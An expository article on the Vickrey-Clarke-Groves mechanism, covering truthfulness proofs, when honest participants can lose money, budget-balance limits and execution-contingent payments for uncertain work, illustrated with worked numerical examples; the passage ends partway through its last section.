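# The VCG mechanism's two weaknesses, participants' losses and computing cost, and the variants that try to repair them

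## What does the VCG mechanism do, and what does it promise?

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a method for choosing an outcome when only the people affected know how much each option is worth to them. A seller can use it to divide several goods among bidders, a town to decide how many streetlights to buy, or a firm to assign jobs. Participants report their values, the mechanism selects the outcome with the highest reported total, and each participant pays for the loss their presence causes the others. These payments make honest reporting each participant's best strategy. The mechanism is named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, whose papers appeared in 1961, 1971 and 1973.

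An honest participant in the VCG mechanism can end with a loss, and the outcome and payments can be very hard to compute. Neither problem arises in every setting, and researchers have designed many variants for settings where one does.

### The setting

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports into an outcome and a list of payments. The standard theory assumes private values, meaning that what an outcome is worth to a participant depends only on what that participant knows. Conitzer's dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* gives a case where this assumption fails. If one bidder at an art auction knows that the painting is a forgery, that knowledge affects what the painting is worth to the other bidders, who may not know this.

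The theory also assumes that preferences are quasilinear, meaning that a participant's utility is the value of the outcome minus the payment, or, for someone who does work, the payment received minus the cost. A bidder who wins something worth 10 and pays 7 has a utility of 3, and one more dollar counts the same however many dollars the bidder already has. Honest reporting stops being a dominant strategy once a bidder runs into a budget limit, as the chapter *Ascending Proxy Auctions* notes. Suppose a bidder with 3 to spend wants one home and values a house at 20 and a flat at 9, and the others' bids set the price of the house at 5 and the flat at 2. If the bidder reports honestly, the bidder wins the house but cannot pay for it. The bidder could have won the flat by reporting a low enough value for the house.

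The VCG mechanism is designed to maximise social welfare, which is the sum of all participants' values for an outcome, minus any costs and ignoring payments. Maximising revenue is a different goal. Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design* gives an example with two bidders whose values are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Selling to the higher bidder at the lower bid raises 1/3 on average. Setting a minimum price of 1/2 increases this to 5/12, but the item then goes unsold when both bidders value it below 1/2, even if they want it.

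### One item

Suppose two bidders value a single item at 8 and 5. The seller wants the first bidder to have it but does not know the values. If the seller gives the item away to whoever reports the highest value, both bidders will exaggerate. If the winner pays their own bid, the first bidder wants to bid just over 5 but has to guess the other bidder's value.

Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed that the highest bidder should win and pay the second-highest bid. Suppose one bidder values the item at 8 and another values it at 5, and each bids that value. The first bidder wins and pays 5. A lower bid would not reduce that price, and the bidder could lose the item. The second bidder could win by bidding above 8, but would then pay 8 for something worth 5 to them. Vickrey also noted that bidders need only work out what the item is worth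 to them, without estimating what their rivals will do.

### Groves payments and the proof

The general rule needs a little notation. Let vᵢ(a) be participant i's true value for outcome a, and let W₋ᵢ(a) be the sum of the values that everyone except i reports for a. The mechanism picks a*, the outcome with the highest total of reported values. A Groves payment charges participant i

pᵢ = hᵢ − W₋ᵢ(a*)

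where hᵢ is any amount that depends only on the other participants' reports. Participant i thus receives a sum equal to everyone else's reported value for the chosen outcome, and pays hᵢ.

Honest reporting is a dominant strategy in the VCG mechanism. Whatever the others report, participant i's utility from the chosen outcome a* is vᵢ(a*) + W₋ᵢ(a*) − hᵢ. Participant i's report cannot change hᵢ, so i wants the outcome that maximises vᵢ(a) + W₋ᵢ(a). If i reports honestly, the mechanism maximises exactly this sum, so no lie can give i a higher utility. This holds even if the others lie, because W₋ᵢ depends on what they report, not on their true values.

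The choice of hᵢ greatly affects payments without changing incentives. Roth (2025), in *Auction Design*, sets it to zero in an auction where two bidders value an item at 5 and 8. The second bidder gets the item and pays nothing, while the first loses and receives 8 from the seller. Each has a utility of 8 and no reason to lie.

### The pivot payment

Clarke's choice of hᵢ is the best total that the others could have reached without i. The resulting pivot payment is

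pᵢ = maxᵦ W₋ᵢ(b) − W₋ᵢ(a*)

where b ranges over the outcomes that are possible when i stays away. This is the others' best welfare without the participant, minus their welfare in the chosen outcome. Nisan applies the name VCG to the whole Groves family. Conitzer follows the commoner habit, adopted from here on, of keeping the name for the pivot payment.

A truthful participant's utility now has a simple form. Substituting the payment into value minus payment gives

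uᵢ = vᵢ(a*) + W₋ᵢ(a*) − maxᵦ W₋ᵢ(b)

The first two terms add up to the best total welfare with i present, and the last is the best total welfare without i. Each participant's net gain is therefore their marginal contribution, the amount their presence adds to the best total. This gain is at least zero whenever adding a participant cannot lower the best total, which is true in ordinary auctions but not in some other settings.

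Suppose three bidders compete for items x and y, and all three bid their true values. A offers 10 for both items together and nothing for either alone, B offers 6 for x, and C offers 7 for y. Giving x to B and y to C yields a welfare of 13, compared with 10 if A gets both, so B and C win.

| Bidder | Others' best welfare without the bidder | Others' welfare in the chosen outcome | Payment | Utility |
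|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 4 | 7 − 4 = 3 |

Without B, the best allocation gives both items to A, for a value of 10. With B, the others get only C's 7, so B pays the difference, 3. B's gain of 3 equals its marginal contribution, 13 − 10. B cannot lower the price by changing its bid, because any bid above 3 wins the same item at the same price, and any bid below 3 gives both items to A. If A raised its bid to 14, it would win and pay 13 for goods it values at 10. Filling in the table takes a separate search for the best allocation without each winner, which is one source of the computing cost.

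The proof shows only that a bidder can't gain by lying alone. If B and C agree to bid 10 each, they still win, and neither pays anything, because the others' total reported value is 10 whether or not that bidder takes part. Brown University's lecture notes *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025) list such collusion among the mechanism's anomalies and note that one bidder can do the same by bidding under several names.

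### Work, trade and the limits on payments

The formula also applies to participants who bear costs. Suppose three contractors can do a job at costs of 4, 7 and 9. The cheapest gets it, so the other two bear no cost. Without the cheapest contractor, the one with a cost of 7 would have done the job, so the pivot payment is −7. The winning contractor therefore receives 7 and gains 3. According to the University of British Columbia's slides *The VCG Mechanism*, the mechanism pays participants who make others better off by existing.

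A designer has little room to change these payments. Conitzer reports Green and Laffont's theorem that, if participants may hold any values, the Groves mechanisms are the only ones that always choose the welfare-maximising outcome and make honesty a dominant strategy. Holmström extended this to narrower sets of values, provided the sets are smoothly connected. Anyone who wants payments outside the Groves family must therefore accept a worse outcome or a weaker guarantee of honesty. Within the family, the designer can still choose hᵢ. Cavallo's redistribution scheme, for example, gives each of n bidders in a single-item auction 1/n of the second-highest bid among the others. With bids of 9, 6 and 3, the winner pays 6 and the three bidders get back 1, 1 and 2.

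The theorem also rules out a balanced budget in some settings. Suppose a seller values an item at 4 and a buyer values it at 7. Under VCG the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 7, so someone else must cover the remaining 3. Nisan uses the uniqueness of the payments to show that no mechanism can avoid such a subsidy if it always makes the efficient trade, makes honesty a dominant strategy and never leaves a trader worse off.

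### Three routes to the same payment

Vickrey had already run into the subsidy problem in 1961. He described a public agency that buys a commodity from all its producers and sells it to all its users, using the cost and demand schedules they report. For the rth unit from a supplier, the agency pays the price that would have cleared the market if that supplier had stopped at r units. A supplier therefore cannot get better terms by reporting a false schedule, and if the false report changes the quantity it sells, the supplier is worse off. But the agency pays out more than it takes in, and Vickrey thought it highly doubtful that anyone could justify running the scheme in full. Ausubel and Milgrom write in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that economists largely ignored the pricing rule for a decade.

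In *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, Clarke (1971) asked how much of a shared good a community should buy when everyone has a reason to understate the benefit and let the neighbours pay. In his scheme, each person is first assigned a share of the cost of every unit as a tax. Suppose streetlights cost 10 each, and Ida's share is 4 and Karl's is 6. Karl reports values of 8, 7 and 3 for the first, second and third light. Ida reports 9, 9 and 8, and neither wants a fourth.

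If Ida had reported nothing, Clarke's rule would have counted her share of 4 as her value, and the street would have had two lights. She pays her share for those two, a fixed charge of 8. Her report adds a third light, for which she pays the cost minus Karl's value, 10 − 3 = 7. This variable charge is her own share of 4 plus the 3 that Karl loses by paying 6 for a light worth 3 to him. So Ida pays for the harm, as in the pivot formula, on top of her share. Karl's report changes nothing, and he pays 18 for three lights. Together they pay 33 for lights that cost 30, which fits Clarke's result that contributions always equal or exceed the cost. Clarke took up choices among separate options in a second paper, though "cryptically" according to *A Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976).

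*Incentives in Teams* (Groves 1973) models a large firm whose head divides a scarce resource among divisions based on their managers' reports. Each division keeps its own profit, and the head adds the profit that the other divisions can expect, given all the reports, minus a constant. Ordinary profit-sharing would also give every manager a reason to care about total profit, but under Groves's rule a manager's pay does not fall when a colleague reports correctly and then runs the division badly. Groves proved that reporting honestly and making good decisions is each manager's best strategy when the other managers do the same, which is a weaker result than the dominance proved above.

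### Grades of honesty and of safety

Guarantees that honesty is best come in several strengths, and so do guarantees that nobody loses.

| Term | What it guarantees | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy truthful | Honest reporting is best whatever the others report | In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 8 does best to bid 8 even if a rival bids 50 as a joke |
| Ex-post incentive compatible | Honest reporting is best for every set of private information, provided the others also report honestly | The sale of the oil tract, below |
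| Bayesian incentive compatible | Honest reporting is best on average over the others' private information, provided they report honestly | Two bidders have values drawn evenly from 0 to 1; the higher report wins and pays half of itself |
| Truthful in expectation | Whatever the others report, honesty is best on average over the mechanism's own random draws | The lottery, below |
| Ex-interim individual rationality | An honest participant who knows only their own information expects no loss | A bidder pays an entry fee of 1 for an auction that brings a gain of 3 on average |
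| Ex-post individual rationality | For every profile of reports, an honest participant's utility is at least zero, averaged over any chance in how the outcome unfolds | A contractor with a cost of 6 receives 20 if the job succeeds and nothing if it fails, at even odds |
| Post-execution individual rationality | An honest participant's utility is at least zero even after all chance has resolved | The same contractor receives 9 on success and 7 on failure |
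| Periodic ex-post participation | In every period, staying is at least as good as leaving given all current information, averaged over the future | A firm pays 5 this month for a licence that will earn 8 next month on average, and perhaps nothing |

Dominant-strategy and ex-post honesty differ most when values are not private. Two firms hold survey results, s₁ and s₂, about an oil tract. The tract is worth to each firm its own result plus half the other's. The firm with the higher report wins and pays one and a half times the lower report. If the results are 10 and 6 and both firms report honestly, the first firm wins a tract worth 13, pays 9, and could not do better with any other report. But if the second firm falsely reports 9, the price is 13.5, and the first firm would do better to report less and lose. With private values the difference is much smaller. Nisan shows that an ex-post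 equilibrium becomes a dominant-strategy equilibrium if the designer removes the actions that nobody uses in equilibrium.

"Ex-post" has more than one meaning in papers about losses, as a small lottery shows. A buyer reports a number r between 0 and 1, wins an item with probability r, and pays r²/2 whether or not they win. A buyer who values the item at 0.8 gains 0.8r − r²/2 on average, which is highest at the honest report, r = 0.8. The honest buyer gains 0.32 on average but has a one-in-five chance of paying 0.32 for nothing. Honesty is best only on average, because a buyer who knew the random draw in advance would report the lowest number that still won. Universal truthfulness, a stricter standard, requires honesty to be best for every draw.

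Conitzer's definition of ex-post individual rationality averages over the mechanism's random draws, so the lottery meets it. Brown University's notes require utility to be non-negative "regardless of the outcome", which the lottery fails if the phrase is read literally. Some papers on uncertain work also use "ex-post" where the table has "post-execution". In the auction of x and y the two standards coincide, because nothing is random once the bids are in. They differ when a contractor can take on a job, do it honestly and still fail.

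## When can an honest participant lose money?

An honest participant can lose under VCG only if their presence lowers the best total welfare. Two conditions together rule this out, making VCG ex-post individually rational. They are called choice-set monotonicity and no negative externalities in the University of British Columbia slides. Choice-set monotonicity means that removing a participant never gives the mechanism a new outcome to choose from. No negative externalities means that every participant values every outcome that is possible without them at zero or more.

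### The proof

Let b* be the outcome that is best for the others when participant i stays away. Take the formula for i's utility, and add and subtract i's own value for b*:

uᵢ = [vᵢ(a*) + W₋ᵢ(a*)] − [vᵢ(b*) + W₋ᵢ(b*)] + vᵢ(b*)

The brackets contain the total values of a* and b* with i present. By choice-set monotonicity, b* is still available when i takes part. The mechanism chose a* as the best available outcome, so the difference between the brackets is at least zero. The last term is at least zero because there are no negative externalities. Therefore uᵢ ≥ 0. The argument assumes only that i is honest, so the guarantee holds even if the others lie. For bidder B in the auction of x and y, the three terms are 13, 10 and 0, so the gain is 3.

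The proof also assumes that a* is the true maximum. If a fast algorithm returns an allocation that is good but not optimal, b* may have a higher total, and an honest participant can lose money, as Nisan and Ronen point out in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011).

An ordinary auction meets both conditions. Removing a bidder only removes the allocations in which that bidder wins something, and bidders value what others win at zero. Maniyar (2026) adds in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* that VCG is the only auction that always finds the best allocation, makes honesty a dominant strategy, never leaves an honest bidder with a loss and never pays a bidder. This uniqueness holds when the bidders' possible values form a convex set that includes valuing everything at zero.

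A bidder who values everything at zero makes a Groves payment of hᵢ minus the best total the others can reach. If this payment is positive, the bidder loses money, and if it is negative, the auction pays the bidder. Avoiding both requires hᵢ to equal the others' best total, which is Clarke's choice. Since hᵢ can't depend on bidder i's report, it must equal that total whatever bidder i's values are.

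### A tenant and a bridge

Suppose a tenant lives in a building that the neighbours want to redevelop. The tenant values staying at 2, while the neighbours value redevelopment at 8 and the existing building at 3. The law forbids redevelopment while the tenant lives there, so the only possible outcome is to keep the building. The neighbours get 3 but would get 8 without the tenant, so the tenant pays the difference of 5 for a home worth 2 and loses 3. Choice-set monotonicity fails here because removing the tenant adds an outcome. A false report would not help, since there is only one outcome to choose. A tenant who valued the home at 6 would pay the same 5 and gain 1, so a loss is possible but not certain when the condition fails.

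Suppose the law changes to let the mechanism move the tenant out. Redevelopment has a total value of 8, compared with 5 for keeping the building, so the tenant leaves, pays nothing and has a utility of 0. The tenant has lost a home worth 2 without compensation, but this doesn't count as a loss under the definition of individual rationality, because the theorem measures losses relative to a utility of 0, which here means having no home.

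The same problem can arise when a town decides whether to build a bridge. Suppose the bridge is worth a combined 10 to everyone except Nora, whom its noise would harm by 4. The total value is 6 with the bridge and 0 without it, so the mechanism chooses to build it. Nora pays nothing, because the others get 10 whether or not she takes part, but she still loses 4. The condition of no negative externalities fails, because the bridge could be built without Nora taking part and is worth −4 to her.

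Whether Nora loses by taking part depends on her outside option, which is what she would get by staying away. If the town would build the bridge anyway, staying away also leaves her with −4, so taking part can't make her worse off and could help her if her harm were larger. With a harm of 12, for example, her report would stop the bridge and she would pay 10 instead of suffering 12. If the town cannot build without her consent, staying away gives her 0, so the mechanism makes her 4 worse off.

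The choice of zero point can hide this loss. The University of British Columbia's slides describe a referendum on a road where nobody places a negative value on the road, though some people prefer not to have it. One could similarly record Nora's values as 0 for the bridge and 4 for no bridge. The decision and the payment stay the same, but both conditions now hold, so the theorem implies no loss. Anyone applying the theorem therefore has to check that a value of zero matches what each participant would have by staying away.

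*Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1998) lets a participant's outside option depend on their private information and on what the mechanism does without them. In its example, firms compete for a valuable technology, and a firm that stays out of the auction must still compete with the winner.

Krishna and Perry also generalise VCG to handle such cases. Their mechanism compares each participant with a chosen reference type, instead of with the participant's absence, and adds that type's outside option. Suppose the town needs Nora's consent, and everyone knows that her harm is between 0 and 6. She is hardest to satisfy if her harm is 6, which would give the bridge a total of 4. If her harm is actually 4, the total is 6, and her utility is the difference, 6 − 4 = 2. In effect she receives 6 whatever harm she reports, which covers any harm she could have. This is still a Groves payment,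 because the 6 does not depend on her report. The people who gain 10 from the bridge have to fund this payment.

### Work that may or may not be needed

The usual complaint about losses concerns work whose outcome is uncertain, and it arises even when both conditions hold. *Algorithms and mechanisms for procuring services with uncertain durations using redundancy* (Stein, Gerding and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which a customer wants a computing task done by a deadline. Success is worth 10 to the customer. Two providers can each attempt the task at a cost of 5, and there is time for one to try after the other fails. Everyone knows that provider 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 and provider 2 with probability 0.8, but only the providers know their own costs. The possible plans compare as follows.

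| Plan | Chance of success | Expected cost | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 only | 0.90 | 5 | 4 |
| Provider 2 only | 0.80 | 5 | 3 |
| Provider 1, then provider 2 if 1 fails | 0.98 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Provider 2, then provider 1 if 2 fails | 0.98 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Both at once | 0.98 | 10 | −0.2 |

VCG chooses the plan worth 4.3, and the customer pays both providers before the work starts. Each payment is the plan's expected welfare, excluding that provider's cost, minus the best expected welfare possible without that provider.

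- Provider 1 receives (9.8 − 0.5) − 3 = 6.3. It always has to work, so its utility is 6.3 − 5 = 1.3.
- Provider 2 receives (9.8 − 5) − 4 = 0.8. It works only one time in ten, so its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

These utilities equal the marginal contributions, 4.3 − 3 and 4.3 − 4, and the theorem holds because neither provider expects a loss. But provider 2's 0.3 is an average. Nine times out of ten it stays idle and keeps its payment of 0.8. One time in ten it has to do a job that costs 5, and it loses 4.2 whether or not it succeeds. The mechanism is therefore ex-post individually rational but not post-execution individually rational. Provider 1 may also fail, but it always gains 1.3 because its payment and cost are both fixed.

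Once called on, provider 2 has a reason to withdraw, because giving back the 0.8 and refusing to work leaves it with 0 instead of −4.2. Stein and colleagues conclude that the mechanism may fail in practice unless the customer can enforce the plan. Withdrawal would remove the second attempt, which at that point is worth 10 × 0.8 − 5 = 3. Since the second attempt is needed one time in ten, expected welfare would fall from 4.3 to 4, the same as if provider 2 had never taken part.

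Free withdrawal also undermines honest reporting. A provider with a true cost of 50 could report a cost of 5, keep the 0.8 whenever provider 1 succeeds, and withdraw whenever provider 1 fails. It would gain 0.72 on average without ever intending to work. The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy assumes that participants carry out the chosen plan.

The customer can charge providers a penalty for withdrawing. In the example, any penalty above 4.2, in addition to returning the 0.8, makes working cheaper than withdrawing for an honest provider 2. Stein and colleagues also consider requiring a deposit at least as large as the highest cost, but warn that this may discourage providers from taking part. Both methods keep provider 2 in the plan, but it still loses money.

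A larger fixed payment would remove the loss, but provider 2 would need to receive 5 whether or not it worked. The customer would then pay 6.3 + 5 = 11.3 for a task worth at most 10. Gerding, Stein and colleagues found in *Scalable Mechanism Design for the Procurement of Services with Uncertain Durations* that payments that depend on what actually happens can remove the reason to withdraw, though not always the loss.

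Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values a mining licence at 8 because it will be worth either 16 or nothing, at even odds. The bidder bids 8, wins and pays 5. Half the time, the licence is worth nothing and the bidder loses 5. This risk is not specific to VCG, because a buyer who paid 5 for the licence in a shop would face it too.

### Why trade needs a subsidy

VCG also keeps both sides from losing money in the earlier sale between a seller with a value of 4 and a buyer with a value of 7, though it needs a subsidy of 3. Both conditions hold because a new trader only adds possible trades, and a trade is worth zero to anyone not involved in it.

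The University of British Columbia's slides give a condition, called no single-agent effect, under which VCG never needs such a subsidy. The condition holds if, whichever participant leaves, the others can do at least as well as they did in the chosen outcome. Every pivot payment is then at least zero. An auction with one seller who doesn't bid meets this condition, because a missing bidder leaves more for the rest. Trade does not, because a buyer has nothing to buy if the seller leaves.

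D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that efficient outcomes are possible without a subsidy if honesty only has to be best on average over the other traders' possible values, but some traders in their mechanisms could expect to lose. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no mechanism can achieve this and also ensure that each trader, knowing their own value, expects no loss. The theorem covers one seller and one buyer with independent values, each spread over an interval without gaps, when the two intervals overlap.

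In a simple case, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and trade happens whenever the buyer's value is higher. A seller with a value of 0.3 then sells with probability 0.7. This seller could claim a value of 0.31, sell almost as often, and gain 0.01 more per sale than a seller whose value really is 0.31. To make honesty worthwhile, the mechanism must give the seller with the lower value at least this extra expected gain. So as the seller's value falls, expected utility must rise at a rate equal to the probability of selling.

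Adding up these increases from a value of 1 down to s shows that a seller with value s must expect at least (1 − s)²/2, which averages 1/6 over all sellers. By the same argument, a buyer with value b must expect at least b²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two traders together must therefore expect at least 1/3 on average, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider has to supply the other 1/6.

VCG needs exactly this subsidy because it gives each trader the whole gain from trade, and so pays out the gain twice. Krishna and Perry prove a more general result for participants with independent private values. Among mechanisms that always choose the best outcome, make honesty best on average and lead nobody to expect a loss, none raises more expected revenue than their generalised VCG mechanism. A mechanism with these properties can therefore balance its budget only if generalised VCG does not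 run an expected deficit.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades won't happen. In the same example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible mechanism makes the trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It captures 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains. A simple bargaining game analysed by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this. Each trader names a price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although a trade would have created a gain of 0.2.

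The theorem does not hold if each person's value can be only one of a few amounts. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, all equally likely. If the two trade at a fixed price of 2 whenever both accept, every worthwhile trade happens without a subsidy and nobody loses.

### Returning the revenue from an auction

Auctions have the opposite budget problem. VCG collects money, which is awkward for a clearinghouse or club that isn't allowed to keep any. Cavallo's redistribution scheme returns only part of the revenue. With bids of 9, 6 and 1 for a single item, the organiser collects 6 and keeps 10/3 after redistribution.

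*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) describes a way to return all the revenue to the bidders by using more than one payment rule. Before bidding starts, the organiser publishes the rules and a procedure for choosing between them that does not depend on the bids. The bidders know which rules are possible but not how likely each one is. Odahara assumes they judge each bid by whichever rule would leave them worst off. In the example below, rule A charges bidder 1 the usual price and splits all the revenue between bidders 2 and 3. Rule B charges bidders 2 and 3 their usual prices and returns all the revenue to bidder 1.

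| Bidder | Bid | Usual payment | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Rule A is always the worst for bidder 1, and rule B for bidders 2 and 3. Each bidder's worst payment is therefore the usual payment, whatever the bids are, so honesty remains a best strategy for bidders who think only about the worst case. No bidder pays more than usual under either rule, so nobody loses money.

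This method cannot replace the subsidy in trade. Odahara proves that, when the organiser fixes in advance which rule is worst for each participant, the method works if and only if the original payments never run a deficit.

The protection against losses also disappears if the bidders know that every rule has at least some minimum probability. Each bidder then gives some weight to every rule. A losing bidder gets nothing, so to protect them from a loss, no rule may charge them. Since their payments must also average zero, they must pay exactly zero under every rule. A balanced budget then requires the winner to pay zero under every rule too, but the winner's payments must average 6. Odahara gives a version with three rules, each with a probability of at least 4/15, in which one rule charges the winner 14 for an item worth 9.

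The assumption about pessimistic bidders also matters. If bidder 2 raises their bid from 6 to 8, they still lose the auction, but their rebate rises from 3 to 4 under rule A and stays at zero under rule B. Odahara points out that a bidder who weighs the rules by their likelihood and thinks rule A might apply would therefore expect to gain from this lie.

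## Does paying after the work is done remove the loss?

Paying providers after the work, according to how it turned out, does not remove the loss. An honest provider's average gain stays the same, and its largest possible loss grows. But providers no longer gain by exaggerating their chance of success, and they no longer gain by refusing work they agreed to do, as long as the customer can collect penalties.

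### Exaggerated chances

In the example with two providers, everyone knew that provider 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 and provider 2 with probability 0.8. Suppose now that these probabilities are private, like the costs. If provider 1 claims that it always succeeds, the customer has no reason to use provider 2. VCG then pays provider 1 a fixed 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 6.3, and its gain rises from 1.3 to 2. Expected welfare falls from 4.3 to 4 because no one attempts the task again if provider 1 fails.

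In an ordinary auction, a bidder's report can affect its payment only by changing the outcome. Here the report also changes how much the customer expects to value a given plan, and VCG bases the provider's payment on that value. The assumption of private values fails because the customer's value depends on something only the provider knows.

Exaggeration can also give the job to the wrong provider. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) shows this with the example of a film company that has images to render. The finished job is worth 300 to the company, and three contractors could attempt it.

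| Contractor | Cost | Chance of success | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.9 | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 1 | 100 |

With honest reports, VCG picks contractor 2 and pays it 270 − 100 = 170, so contractor 2 gains 20. If contractor 1 claims to be certain of success, its apparent welfare rises to 200, and it wins and receives 300 − 120 = 180. It gains 80 even though it has a 50% chance of failing.

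A flat reward for success would not stop contractors from overstating their chance of success. A contractor with no costs and a one-in-ten chance of succeeding loses nothing by claiming certainty, because at worst it earns nothing. Deterring such claims requires the contractor to pay something when it fails.

### Payment by result for a single job

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, replace the promised value in the payment with the value that the customer actually gets. The job goes to the contractor with the highest reported welfare, and that contractor receives

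V·s − h

where V is the value of the finished job, s is 1 if the contractor succeeds and 0 if it fails, and h is the best expected welfare that the others' reports offer without this contractor. The other contractors pay and receive nothing.

If contractor 1 claims certainty under this rule, it receives 180 if it succeeds and pays 120 if it fails. It receives 30 on average but its cost is 100, so it now loses 70 on average by lying. An honest contractor 2 receives 200 if it succeeds and pays 100 if it fails. It still gains 20 on average, but it gains 50 nine times out of ten and loses 250 one time in ten.

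Honesty remains a dominant strategy in this simple case. A contractor with a true chance p and cost c expects pV − c − h from the job, so it wants the job when pV − c exceeds h, and an honest report wins the job in exactly those cases. The contractor is in the same position as a bidder in a second-price auction who values the item at pV − c and faces a price of h. The other contractors do no work, so it does not matter whether their reports are true.

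The film company ends up with 100 whether or not the job succeeds. If contractor 2 succeeds, the company gets 300 and pays 200, and if contractor 2 fails, the company collects a fine of 100. In effect, the contractor buys the project for 100 and takes on all the risk. Porter and colleagues acknowledged that the fine may be undesirable and did not know how to avoid it.

The customer's protection disappears when a project needs several contractors. Suppose two tasks are worth 3 together and nothing separately. Only Ana can do one, and only Ben can do the other. Each has a cost of either 0 or 2, and neither ever fails. If Ana's cost is 2 and Ben's is 0, the project is worth doing, so Ana must receive at least 2. She must also receive at least 2 when both costs are 0, or she would claim that hers was 2. The same holds for Ben, so the customer then pays at least 4 for something worth 3. Porter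 and colleagues use this argument to prove that no mechanism can always choose the best plan, make honesty a dominant strategy and protect both the contractors and the customer from expected losses. When both costs are 0, their own rule pays Ana and Ben 3 each.

### When others judge the provider

Contractors can misjudge their own reliability. In one of Ramchurn and colleagues' examples, a contractor honestly reports a high chance of success because it thinks its past images were good enough for a feature film, but the film company disagrees. Their mechanism therefore has each contractor rate the others' reliability as well as its own, and combines the ratings into a single estimate that they call trust. If a contractor rates itself at 0.9 with a weight of 0.4, and two rivals each rate it at 0.5 with a weight of 0.3, its trust is 0.36 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.66.

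An opinion can change who gets the job, so the people giving opinions need a reason to be honest too. Ramchurn and colleagues let any participant's payment depend on whether the job succeeds, even if that participant does none of the work. They prove that honesty is then best for a participant who takes the others' stated opinions at face value.

### Execution-contingent VCG

Neither of these mechanisms sends in a second provider when the first one fails. Gerding and colleagues and Stein and colleagues extend payment by result to plans of that kind, under the name execution-contingent VCG. The customer collects reports of costs and chances, chooses the plan with the highest expected welfare and carries it out. Afterwards each provider i in the plan receives

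V·s − C₋ᵢ − w₋ᵢ

where s is 1 if anyone finished the task in time and 0 otherwise, C₋ᵢ is the total reported cost of the other providers who actually worked, and w₋ᵢ is the best expected welfare without provider i, according to the others' reports. Providers outside the plan pay and receive nothing.

The proof that honesty is best follows the one for ordinary VCG. Suppose the others are honest, and subtract provider i's own cost from its payment if it worked. Its utility is then

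(V·s − the costs of everyone who worked) − w₋ᵢ

The part in brackets is the welfare that actually resulted. Its average depends on the true chances, and provider i's report can affect it only by changing the plan. If provider i is honest, the customer has true information about everyone and picks the plan with the highest average welfare. Provider i cannot change w₋ᵢ, so no false report can raise its average utility. An honest provider's average utility equals its marginal contribution, so it is at least zero.

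In the example with two providers, w₋₁ is 3 and w₋₂ is 4. The customer still plans to call on provider 2 only if provider 1 fails.

| What happens | Chance | Actual welfare | Provider 1's payment | Provider 1's utility | Provider 2's payment | Provider 2's utility | Customer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 succeeds | 0.90 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only provider 2 succeeds | 0.08 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 1 | −4 | 7 |
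| Both fail | 0.02 | −10 | −8 | −13 | −9 | −14 | 17 |
| Average | | 4.3 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

The average payments and utilities are the same as under ordinary VCG. If provider 1 now claims to be certain of success, the customer drops provider 2, and provider 1's average utility falls from 1.3 to 4 − 3 = 1.

Paying after the work is done moves risk from the customer to the providers. Under ordinary VCG, the customer paid 7.1 in advance and lost all of it if both providers failed. Now provider 1 can lose money too, one time in ten, and provider 2's worst loss has grown from 4.2 to 14. A fixed bonus that covered these losses would have to be at least 13 for provider 1 and 14 for provider 2, on a task worth 10. Porter and colleagues rejected such bonuses for their own mechanisms as too expensive.

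### Refusing work and denying success

Once provider 1 has failed, provider 2 expects to lose 6 by working, since it ends with −4 if it succeeds and −14 if it fails. But if it refuses, the task fails and it owes the customer 9. Working is therefore better by 3, which is also what the second attempt is worth to everyone together. Stein and colleagues conclude that the customer needs no separate penalty or deposit to keep providers in the plan.

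That conclusion assumes that the customer can collect the 9. A provider that can leave without paying ends with 0, which is better than −6. If neither the law nor a contract secures the debt, the customer would need a deposit of 9 from provider 2 and 8 from provider 1 before the work starts. Provider 2 would then deposit 9 for an average gain of 0.3.

The customer also has an incentive to lie about the outcome. It does best when both providers fail, because it then collects 17. If provider 2 finishes the task and the customer denies it, the customer keeps a result worth 10 and each provider's payment falls by 10, so the customer's utility rises from 7 to 27. Stein and colleagues assume that the task's success is easy to verify. When quality is a matter of opinion, as with the film company's images, someone other than the customer would have to judge it.

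### Why honesty depends on the others

Execution-contingent VCG is ex-post incentive compatible, but honesty is not a dominant strategy. Stein and colleagues show this by changing the example so that provider 1 can never finish the task in time but still claims a 0.9 chance of doing so. If provider 2 is honest, the customer chooses the same plan as before. Provider 1 always fails, so provider 2 always has to work, and its average utility is 8 − 5 − 5 − 4 = −6.

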